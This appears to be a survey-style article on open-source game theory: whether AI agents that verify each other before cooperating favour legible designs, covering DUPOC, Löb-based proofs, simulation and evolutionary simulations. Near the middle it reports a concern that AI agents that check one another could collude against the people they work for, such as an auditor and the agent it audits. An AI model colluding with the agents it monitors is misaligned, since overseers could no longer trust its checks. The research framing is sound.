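# Selection for Legibility over Capability or Goodness among AI Agents That Can Inspect Each Other

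## How cooperation based on inspection could favour agents that are easy to verify

AI agents are programs that search, negotiate, buy, sell and write code for a person or company with little supervision. As their number grows, they deal with each other more often, and one program can examine another far more closely than people can examine each other. Since the 1980s, economists and computer scientists have studied games between programs that can read each other, mainly to learn when this makes cooperation possible. If agents cooperate only with agents whose behaviour they can verify, then being easy to verify is an advantage, and such designs may spread whether or not they are the most capable or have the best values.

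*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes an agent that buys a laptop for its user from a merchant's agent. The two agents verify each other's identities, the merchant's agent checks its stock, the buyer's agent pays within limits set by its user, and the merchant's agent starts delivery. Suppose the buyer's agent can choose between two sellers. One runs on a short public rule (cost plus eight per cent, dispatch in two days, refunds on return) that the buyer's agent can read in full. The other runs on a large neural network that finds better machines at lower prices and treats customers honestly, but no outsider can work out why it makes a particular offer. The buyer's agent can verify who each seller is, but that doesn't establish what the seller will do once it has the money. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) describes the buyer's task as inferring both what the object is worth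 to the buyer's principal and how the seller generated the offer. The second inference is trivial for the rule-based seller, so a cautious buyer may well choose that seller even though its laptop is worse and costs more.

### Legibility, verification, capability and good values

Legibility is how easily and reliably other agents can tell what an agent will do by inspecting it. An agent verifies another when it confirms that the other has a stated property, by proof, simulation, testing or a trusted certificate. A certificate is a statement by a trusted party that lets others skip their own inspection. Capability is how well an agent does its tasks, whether or not others trust it. Good values are aims worth promoting, which differ from a readiness to cooperate with whoever is checking. A design is the architecture, weights or program that many agents may share.

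An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. The neural seller is capable and, by stipulation, has decent values, but it is barely legible. A one-line program that defects against everybody is about as legible as a program can get, but no sensible agent would cooperate with it. Legibility helps an agent only if it lets others predict that the agent will cooperate. An agent whose only aim is to fill the world with paperclips could have a short, checkable rule for honouring its contracts, and its partners could verify the rule and trade with it despite its terrible values.

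Legibility also depends on the inspector. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe an agent that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and an opponent whose single line of code always defects. If the agent's proof budget (the length of the longest proof it will consider) is ten characters, it finds nothing, because even this obvious fact needs a longer proof. A budget of a billion characters is ample. When the inspector is a language model rather than a proof checker, legibility becomes a matter of degree. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls a strategy legible to a group of readers if their classification of it matches its behaviour. Language models can recognise a paraphrased strategy, which a strict comparison of code can't, but they sometimes mistake a cooperative strategy for a hostile one.

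### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of a deal that either side could spoil. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. In the laptop deal, the seller cooperates by shipping the machine it described, and the buyer cooperates by paying without raising a baseless dispute. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

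| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of -1 against a defector. If both players therefore defect, they earn 0 each, when they could have earned 2 each by cooperating.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a program game in which Alice and Bob each submit a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game because a player who switches to a defecting program also changes the other program's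 input, and so its action. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Both earn 2, and a player who submits anything else faces a defecting opponent and earns at most 0. DUPOC cooperates only if it proves within its budget that the opponent will cooperate, so the two programs don't have to match.

People can play this game only metaphorically, if at all. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld points out that one person may have a vague model of how another's brain works but can't read that person's source code or run them. Software can be read and run, and its owner may have independent reasons to allow both. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each run by an AI system and with $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming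 at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units; if both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The funds might publish their code for other reasons, such as donors demanding it or outsiders being able to find bugs. Each system could then make its donation depend on what it reads in the other's code.

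### The argument

The case for selection in favour of legibility rests on four premises.

1. Agents cooperate with another agent only when they can verify that it will cooperate.
2. Designs differ in how easily other agents can verify them.
3. The gains from cooperation are large compared with what an agent can earn through capability alone.
4. People, companies and agents copy the designs that earn more.

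It follows that legible designs spread, whatever values they hold beyond the property that their partners check.

An illustrative calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose two cooperative designs deal with partners who insist on verification. If a check succeeds, both sides cooperate and earn 2 units each; if it fails, both defect and earn nothing. Partners manage to verify the legible design in 90% of encounters and the opaque one in 30%, so the legible design averages 1.8 units per encounter and the opaque one 0.6. The opaque design matches this only if its greater capability is worth 1.2 units per encounter. In general, if *p* and *q* are the chances that a partner verifies the legible and the opaque design, and *c* is the opaque design's advantage in capability, the legible design earns more when 2(*p* − *q*) > *c*. If partners don't insist on verification, or if all designs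 are equally easy to verify, the left-hand side is zero and capability decides which design earns more. If mutual cooperation were worth 0.2 units instead of 2, the opaque design would win with a capability advantage of just over 0.12.

Premise 1, that agents cooperate only after verification, is probably the easiest of the four to challenge. Human traders rely on repeated dealings, reputation and courts, and agents could do the same. The best reply is that these substitutes may work less well for software. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* notes that easily replaced identities, scores that don't carry over between platforms and model updates all make reputation a weaker constraint on agents. It predicts that verification will come first in frequent and high-value relationships, so the premise would become true of some markets well before others. Some markets also discourage inspection.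 Oesterheld told AXRP that trading firms keep their bots secret because the trading between them is roughly zero-sum. Full openness can hurt an agent in less adversarial bargaining too. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) illustrates its test market with a buyer that will pay at most $100 and a merchant that will accept no less than $90, who settle on $95 without learning each other's limits. The buyer would have a hard time getting that price if its limit were visible. The premise is therefore more plausible if the inspecting agent verifies one narrow property, such as delivery on the agreed terms, and leaves the rest private.

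Simple programs clearly differ in legibility (premise 2). Critch and colleagues observe that DUPOC doesn't cooperate with an opponent made of "spaghetti code", even one that would have cooperated, because it can't analyse the code in time. But capable modern agents may all be hard to inspect. The question that opens the forum thread *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. If every competitive design is about equally opaque, selection for legibility can have little effect. Testing from the outside is a poor substitute for inspection. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program can behave differently on all other inputs without the player noticing. Testing therefore deters cheating only when the program can't tell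 a test from a real interaction. Builders could instead design agents for inspection from the start. A 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, suggests that two AIs would find it much easier to verify a new AI that they build together than to verify what code an existing one is running.

Premise 3 assumes large gains from cooperation, which are hard to measure. In Glass's game, one player reads the other's written strategy and then either splits a sum of money or keeps all of it. With a sum of 60 and the utility function Glass chose, receiving one split makes up for offering about five. A strategy that readers mistake for an exploiter therefore loses roughly five times as much as one that wrongly shares. The ratio depends on the chosen numbers, but it shows how being misread can do an agent more harm than misjudging others. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019)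 gives a broader reason to expect large gains. It argues that the cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number, which limits how large a firm can grow. Agents that could escape that limit would gain a lot, but this is an argument about what is possible, and nobody has measured the gain.

The usual model of copying (premise 4) is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. The model suits software better than most things because copying a program takes almost no resources. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), relays the writer Scott Alexander's worry that AIs replicate so fast that competition among them could strip away any value that doesn't help them spread. But companies choose models for many reasons, including price, brand and regulation, so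 an agent's earnings from dealing with other agents may have only a small effect on whether anyone deploys more copies of it.

### What would follow

The argument implies no selection for or against good values in themselves, because two designs that partners can verify equally well gain the same from cooperation whatever else they want. Selection against good values requires a further assumption, that they are harder to verify or a disadvantage in some other way. Dai makes a claim of this sort in the forum thread, where he argues that AIs with simpler values, such as paperclip maximizers, would find it easier to state their values explicitly and to build joint successors with other AIs. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, addresses the broader question of whether good values carry inherent disadvantages in competition.

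Three drawbacks are said to come with the spread of legible designs. Builders may give up performance to make an agent easier to verify, a loss called the capability cost of legibility. In the laptop case, the user gets a worse machine. Verification also takes time and computation, and the total grows with the number of partners unless agents fall back on certificates. Finally, if agents find familiar designs easiest to verify, the population may drift towards a monoculture, in which most agents share a design or its main components. A single flaw could then make many agents fail at once, which is known as correlated failure.

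Some researchers see the reward for legibility as an advantage. Critch and colleagues list it among the attractive features of DUPOC, which never cooperates with an opponent that is going to defect but still gives other agents a reason to be cooperative and easy to read. They leave open under what conditions a population containing such agents would evolve until every member rewards legible cooperation. Glass finds a similar incentive to be legibly cooperative, since players read each other's strategies before deciding how to treat them. In Glass's tournament, the strategy that always takes came last. Duclaux and colleagues are warier because, when developers rely on AI agents to check one another, cooperation between those agents may be collusion against the people they work for. Trust that benefits both a buyer and a seller may therefore be harmful between an auditor and the agent it audits.

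### Which evidence bears on which premise

No study has tested the whole argument. Theorems about programs that read each other bear on whether an agent can safely make its cooperation depend on verification (premise 1) and on which opponents it can verify at all (premise 2). Experiments with language models, such as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), also bear on premise 1, because they show whether real models act on what they read in another agent's program. Comparisons of interpretable and opaque systems bear on premises 2 and 3, because they measure how much capability a legible design loses, and estimates of the resources that verification uses show how much of the gain from cooperation is left after checking. Evolutionary models assume copying and work out which designs then take over, so they test whether the conclusion follows from the premises but can't support premise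 4 itself. Assessing the clause about values requires philosophical argument about whether good aims are harder to verify than bad ones, and assessing the fear of monoculture requires data on how often systems with shared components fail together. Only evidence from deployed agents can show whether buyers' agents turn away sellers they can't analyse, and whether anyone copies the sellers they choose. There is little such evidence, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, still poses as a question how one agent in a marketplace verifies another's identity and trustworthiness.

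## Mathematical results on which cooperative agents can be verified

One program can check another by comparing its code with a known text, by proving a theorem about what it will do, or by running it. Each method can support cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents can safely make their cooperation depend on verification, as premise 1 requires. But a cooperative program that passes one kind of check may fail another, so a design's legibility depends on the method used. This matters for premise 2, that some designs are easier to verify than others.

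### Exact match

The oldest solution is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan (2026), Oesterheld said that researchers reinvented the program game about three times after 1984 and that all of the early papers arrived at this same program. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) recounts Tennenholtz's more general result that programs that compare code in this way can sustain any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

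CliqueBot's check takes very little time because it only compares two texts, without interpreting them. This is true even if the texts are the weights of a neural network that nobody can interpret, so the opaque laptop seller described earlier could be perfectly verifiable to its own copies.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a designer who writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Designers who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but that is much harder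 if they write complicated programs independently and at different times.

Exact matching therefore rewards standardization but gives no advantage to simple code. It can also penalize capability, because any improvement changes the code, and an upgraded agent loses its old partners until they install the same version.

A program can fool looser checks of its text. Some entrants in an early tournament wrote programs that looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway. Researchers have since looked for programs that respond to what an opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. They call this robustness, though Oesterheld acknowledges that they haven't formally defined it.

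### How DUPOC uses proofs

DUPOC replaces the comparison of texts with a search for a proof:

```
DUPOC with budget k, facing an opponent:
    go through every possible proof of at most k symbols
    if one of them proves "this opponent cooperates with me":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every program can be encoded as a number, so the system can describe programs, and DUPOC can search for proofs about opponents written in any programming language.

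No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. DUPOC may miss a chance to cooperate, but it never cooperates with a defector, whatever its budget. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

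The guarantee requires DUPOC to read the code its opponent actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues also studied a version that receives only probabilities about which program it is facing. Opponents can exploit that version because the program it has proved cooperative may not be the one it is playing against.

### Why two DUPOCs cooperate

When DUPOC meets its own copy, the two cooperate if their budgets are large. This result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it looks as if both searches must run out and both copies defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, and after five minutes of discussion around 95% of them wrongly answered that both copies would defect.

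The explanation is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □ₖ*p* for the claim that the statement *p* has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Critch proved a theorem that, in the form needed here, runs as follows:

> If the system can prove that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then it can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

In words, if a short enough proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement is true, at least for large budgets. Let *p*(*k*) be "DUPOC with budget *k* cooperates with its copy". If this statement has a proof of at most *k* symbols, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so the statement is true. The theorem's condition therefore follows from DUPOC's code.

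The proof of the theorem shows how the agents escape the regress. Applied to two DUPOCs, it has four steps.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says "if Ψ has a short proof, the two agents cooperate". "Short" here means well under *k* symbols. A standard tool of logic, the diagonal lemma, allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a short proof. The system can check that proof, so with some more symbols it can also prove that Ψ has a short proof. Together with Ψ itself, this yields a proof that the agents cooperate, still within *k* symbols.
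3. Both agents would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, the agents cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so this reasoning is a proof of Ψ.
4. The length of this proof hardly depends on *k*, because only the digits needed to write *k* grow. For large *k* the proof therefore counts as short. Since Ψ has a short proof, the agents cooperate.

The system can carry out all of this reasoning itself, so the proof of cooperation is among those that each DUPOC searches. If the budget is too small for this proof, both copies defect. The theorem shows that a large enough budget exists but doesn't give its size. Step 2 assumes that the system can check its own proofs without too many extra symbols. Critch argued that the extra length should grow in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own proof system, which is enough for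 the theorem, and that step alone took 96,000 lines of Lean.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided both are "G-fair". A G-fair agent cooperates whenever there is a proof, within a certain length, that its opponent cooperates. This limit is a base length plus an amount, G, that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other if their base lengths are large enough, even if their authors used different languages and styles. Critch and colleagues also describe agents that cooperate with probability *q* once they have proved that the opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two such agents meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

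### Which cooperators DUPOC rewards

DUPOC accepts far more partners than CliqueBot does, but it still defects against reliable cooperators whose "spaghetti code" it can't analyse within its budget. It does cooperate with G-fair agents, which themselves reward legible cooperation. As Critch and colleagues point out, its presence therefore gives other agents a reason to favour legible partners as well as to be legible.

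For example, suppose two programs, one plain and one tangled, both always cooperate. The shortest proof of this has 400 symbols for the plain program and 40,000 for the tangled one. A DUPOC with a budget of 10,000 symbols finds the proof for the plain program and cooperates, so both earn 2. It finds no proof for the tangled program and defects, so DUPOC earns 3 and the tangled program earns -1. The two programs behave identically, and the plain one earns 3 more only because its cooperation is easier to prove.

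DUPOC's budget determines which programs it can verify. With a budget of 300 it would exploit both programs, and with 50,000 it would cooperate with both. Its owner has no reason to increase the budget that far, since DUPOC now earns 3 by exploiting the tangled program and would earn only 2 after verifying it. The tangled program's owner does have a reason to change, and can tidy the code and earn 2 or switch to defecting and earn 0, either of which leaves one fewer illegible cooperator. But if the tangled program were also a DUPOC, it would defect too, both sides would earn 0, and both would gain from a larger budget.

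Being easy to verify as a cooperator isn't enough to do well against every inspector. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof shows that the opponent doesn't let defectors take advantage of it. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version of PrudentBot with a limited budget exists and that it defects against unconditional cooperators. An unconditional cooperator would therefore get a payoff of -1 against PrudentBot, however short the proof that it cooperates.

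### Cooperation that may be too costly to prove

The tangled program's owner can solve the problem by tidying the code, but DUPOC also can't verify some programs that are already short and tidy. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), DUPOC's mirror image, defects if it proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues show that two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC. The bounded Löb theorem applies here too, because a proof that they will defect makes them defect.

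In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that CUPOD cooperates with a DUPOC that has the same budget, while DUPOC defects against it, if the proof system treats the two actions symmetrically. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code produces CUPOD, and the same exchange turns any proof in the system into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs therefore take opposite actions when they meet, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must be the one that defects. CUPOD earns -1 at every shared budget, even though its code is only a few lines long and its cooperation is real.

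CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC because its own search for a proof fails, and showing that a search fails can require a long proof. Duclaux and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that looks for a proof that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and if not, it defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and a sound system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If the failure of a search could always be proved within that search's own length limit, the program would have found a proof that it defects. Proving that a search fails must therefore sometimes take more symbols than the search allows.

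This becomes a problem for cooperation when DUPOC faces CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD and cooperates unless it finds one. Against DUPOC the search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates at every budget. To cooperate in return, DUPOC must prove within its budget of *k* symbols that a search with a budget of *k* symbols fails.

A human reader would see at once that the search fails, since DUPOC isn't CUPOD. A proof in the formal system must also rule out a short contradiction in the system itself, because an inconsistent system would prove every statement, including the false one that DUPOC is CUPOD. Logicians don't know whether such a proof can fit into about *k* symbols. If DUPOC can find one, both agents earn 2. Otherwise, DUPOC defects and earns 3, while CupodTrollBot earns -1.

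The outcome therefore depends on an open question about proof length. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that DUPOC finds no such proof, and repeat their analysis assuming it does. Of the 78 pairings they studied among twelve programs, nine depend on questions of this kind. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, a similar program that also requires a proof before it cooperates.

It is unclear how much this matters for real agents, because CupodTrollBot is contrived and easy to fix. A version that compared the two texts directly would behave the same way, and a DUPOC with an ample budget should be able to verify it. Legibility therefore depends on how a program reaches its decision as well as on what it decides. An inspector with a large enough budget advantage could verify even the original, because a proof of some length always exists.

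The difficulty is more serious when agents with equal budgets all inspect each other. Their behaviour often depends on searches that fail, so inspecting others carefully can make an agent harder to inspect. For example, under the default assumption, PrudentBot defects even against its own copy because it cannot prove that the copy would defect against an unconditional defector. The copy would do so only because one of its own searches fails.

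Even experts can misjudge what a short program will do. Critch and colleagues introduced DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program if it can search through long enough proofs. Finding a proof of the implication makes DIMCID defect, and the implication is then trivially true because DIMCID does not cooperate. A proof of the implication would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

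### Whether proof search is practical

These results measure only the number of symbols in a proof and leave out the computation needed to find it. The basic form of DUPOC looks for a proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 printable characters, the number of strings of 10,000 characters is a 1 followed by 20,000 zeros, so no computer could finish the search in the illustration. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that the search could be prohibitive and credit the objection to Oesterheld. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* calls it very challenging to prove what an arbitrary program will do.

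Critch and colleagues reply that the theorems don't depend on the order in which agents search through proofs. If each DUPOC starts with the known proof that DUPOCs cooperate, both finish in a fraction of a second. For other opponents, Critch and colleagues expect the search to rely on heuristics from existing proof software. An agent could also supply a proof along with its code, so its partner would only have to check the proof. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length, so a computer could check 40,000 symbols quickly.

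If agents could supply proofs to their partners, selection would favour those whose builders can produce a proof, even if the design isn't simple. In the illustration, the tangled program could supply its long proof, and a partner that read all of it would cooperate. The plain program would then lose most of its advantage.

The reply is convincing for standard programs but less so for unusual ones. Critch and colleagues concede that the faster agents need to verify each other, the less freedom they have in how they are implemented. A ready-made proof covers only the programs it was written for, so agents must stay close to a common implementation to be checked quickly. This brings back some of the standardization that exact matching requires. In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DUPOCs could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they left open how far the two implementations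 could differ.

Duclaux and colleagues don't settle that question, because they prove what the programs would do but don't run the searches, which they consider computationally impractical. Their work does suggest that machine-checked proofs are becoming easier to produce, since language models wrote most of its 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. The proofs all concern programs with a few lines of code. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an agent built on a large neural network.

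### Simulation

Instead of relying on proofs, an agent can run its opponent's program and observe the result. If both agents always do this, neither program finishes, because each keeps running the other. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to see how it would play against this program, and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

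When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another one inside it, but every level has a chance ε of stopping the chain. If ε is 5%, there are 19 nested simulations on average, and the chain is certain to end. The innermost program cooperates unconditionally and each program above it copies the one it simulates, so both players always cooperate.

Unlike DUPOC, the program cooperates with defectors 5% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.05 units per encounter with them and the defector gains 0.15. Defectors still do worse than cooperators, who would gain 2.

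The table extends the earlier illustration and gives each opponent's average payoff, assuming that a budget of 10,000 symbols is enough for two DUPOCs to cooperate.

| Opponent | Against CliqueBot | Against DUPOC (budget 10,000) | Against the simulating program (ε = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the inspecting program | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy with an added comment | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain program that always cooperates | -1 | 2 | 2 |
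| Tangled program that always cooperates | -1 | -1 | 2 |
| Program that always defects | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The tangled program does as well as the plain one against the simulating program. Cooper and colleagues consider it an advantage that simulation treats programs the same if they act the same, and they note that it works on programs that are hard to interpret. This seriously challenges premise 2, because if partners can verify a legible and an opaque design equally often, capability alone decides which one earns more. The neural laptop seller could win the buyer's trust without anyone understanding its network, if its owner lets the buyer's agent run it.

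That condition may be hard to meet outside the model. An owner might refuse to hand over a runnable copy, and 19 nested runs of a large model would be expensive. Like testing, simulation also works only if the program can't tell it from a real interaction. In a program game it can't, because it receives the same kind of input in either case, but a deployed agent might notice the difference. Where simulation does work, it doesn't have to replace proof, because a simulating program and a proof-based one can form a cooperative equilibrium with each other.

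Groups of three or more are harder because a program that simulates two opponents starts up to two new chains at every level. If ε is below one half, simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels deep it will go, then runs the others on a shortened sequence so that they go less deep. The process is then certain to end, but its expected running time is still infinite for small ε unless the programs store and reuse earlier results.

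With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Without shared random numbers, some cooperation breaks down. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. If the programs randomize independently, a pirate can defect three quarters of the time and average more than 10.6 pieces, because the other two can't coordinate their punishment. Even with shared random numbers, the process is guaranteed to end for differently written programs only if they follow certain rules, such as passing on the random sequence in the prescribed form. An agent with opaque code can follow those rules, but only if its designer knows the convention and builds it in.

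## Evolutionary models of populations that inspect before cooperating

Because DUPOC rewards both legible cooperators and the agents that reward them, Critch and colleagues suspected that it could reshape a population. In their Open Problem 2, they ask under what conditions a population containing DUPOCs will evolve until every agent is G-fair, meaning that it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. An answer would show when copying successful programs (premise 4) produces a population that rewards legibility.

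Open Problem 2, one of ten posed by Critch and colleagues, is still unsolved. In 2026 Duclaux and colleagues worked on four of the others. They settled two, built the program required by a third, and reduced the fourth to questions about proof length. They also simulated populations of competing programs, and these simulations are the closest thing to evidence on Open Problem 2.

### Eight programs in competition

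The simulated populations contain eight programs. Four of them decide by running the opponent against some third program.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies what it does |
| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
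| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| DUPOC | Defects unless it proves that the opponent will cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect |

The payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues first listed every equilibrium, including those in which players choose among programs at random, and found three groups. In one, everybody always cooperates and earns 2. In another, everybody defects and earns 0. The third contains only one equilibrium, a mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot in which both players cooperate in 11 of 18 encounters and earn 1.5 on average.

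They then used replicator dynamics, with programs meeting at random, to find out which group a population reaches. All 1,000 populations, each started from a random mixture, ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It was the sole survivor in only eight runs. It survived with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot in 955 runs, with only TitForTatBot in 30 and with only CooperateBot in seven.

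These three programs cooperate in every pairing, so each earns 2 whatever its share, and selection can't favour one over another. But only some mixes keep out newcomers, which can invade if they earn more than 2. If CooperateBot has a share *a* and TitForTatBot a share *b*, a new DefectBot earns 3*a*, because only CooperateBot lets it defect unpunished, so it can invade if *a* is above two thirds. A new OBot earns 2*a* + 3*b*, since it cooperates with CooperateBot and exploits TitForTatBot. To keep both out, DUPOC, which inspects its opponents, must make up at least one ninth of the population, the minimum that Duclaux and colleagues report. At that minimum, two thirds of the population are CooperateBots, which cooperate with everybody.

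This isn't the outcome that Open Problem 2 describes. TitForTatBot, which survived in 985 runs, isn't G-fair. For example, it defects against EBot, even though a short proof would show that EBot cooperates with it. CooperateBot is G-fair only in the trivial sense that it cooperates with every program, including defectors. Cooperation spread through the whole population in these runs, but rewarding legible cooperation usually didn't. Once every program earned 2, there was no selection pressure for the remaining programs to adopt it.

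In the simulations, cooperation was slightly less likely to take over when DUPOC could verify more of the programs that cooperate with it. DBot and EBot both cooperate with DUPOC, but whether DUPOC can prove this depends on an open question about proof length. Under the default assumption it can't, so DUPOC defects and earns 3 against each of them, while they earn -1. If it can, all of them earn 2 in these encounters, but only 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. A plausible reason is that DUPOC no longer profits from defecting against these programs, while DBot, which DefectBot can exploit, lasts longer. Even when DUPOC can verify EBot, EBot doesn't survive in the cooperative equilibria, because TitForTatBot exploits it.

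Duclaux and colleagues repeated the default analysis with other sets of programs. Every population still reached full cooperation when they removed CUPOD or expanded the set to twelve programs. With ten programs, 97.5% did. That set included DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC. DefectBot gets a payoff of 3 against it and DUPOC gets nothing, so a rare DUPOC has trouble spreading among defectors. The program is contrived, but it illustrates how other agents can single out a legible design for bad treatment as well as good.

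### Cooperation when programs see only part of each other

In another set of simulations, each program received probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing, instead of reading its opponent's code. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability at or above the caution level. A caution level of 0.8, for example, required at least 80%.

Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that a signal removes. At 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent exactly. They used two kinds of signal. One tends to mix up programs that behave alike, and the other mixes up programs with similar code.

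Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At 0.48, a program is on average about as uncertain as if it were guessing among three equally likely opponents. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation appeared.

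| Caution | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below the threshold, populations settled on defection, except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Having a single threshold also depends on the default assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation still prevails at high transparency, but at some caution levels it also appears in separate bands at lower transparency.

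These results support premise 1 more than they support selection for legibility. They show that agents which act on what they learn about each other can make cooperation spread, even without complete information. But the experimenters set one level of transparency for the whole population, so no program can gain by becoming more transparent than its rivals. The simulations also leave out two other parts of the argument. In them, inspection uses no resources, however long a proof the program must look for, and all designs are equally capable. Two simple calculations show how much these omissions matter.

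### Illustration (a): when designs differ in capability

Suppose that designs also differ in how much they produce on their own and that, as in the earlier calculation, an agent earns 2 from cooperation when its partner verifies it and nothing otherwise. If partners verify a legible design in 90% of encounters and an opaque one in 50%, the legible design earns an average of 0.8 more per encounter. Under replicator dynamics, it therefore spreads if its own output per encounter is less than 0.8 below the opaque design's, whether or not its values are good.

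The calculation assumes that only one side needs to pass a check. In a population where all agents inspect each other, both checks must succeed for a deal. Two legible agents then cooperate in 81% of encounters, a mixed pair in 45% and two opaque agents in 25%. The legible design's advantage from cooperation is 0.4 when the design is rare and 0.72 when almost every agent uses it, because it does best with partners that are also easy to verify.

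The outcome can therefore depend on how common each design is at the start. If legibility means giving up 0.6 of output, the legible design takes over only if its starting share is above 62.5%, and below that share it disappears. A legible newcomer could fail against an established opaque design, even though a population that was already legible would have stayed legible. This is a problem for the argument if the most capable designs are opaque and arrive first.

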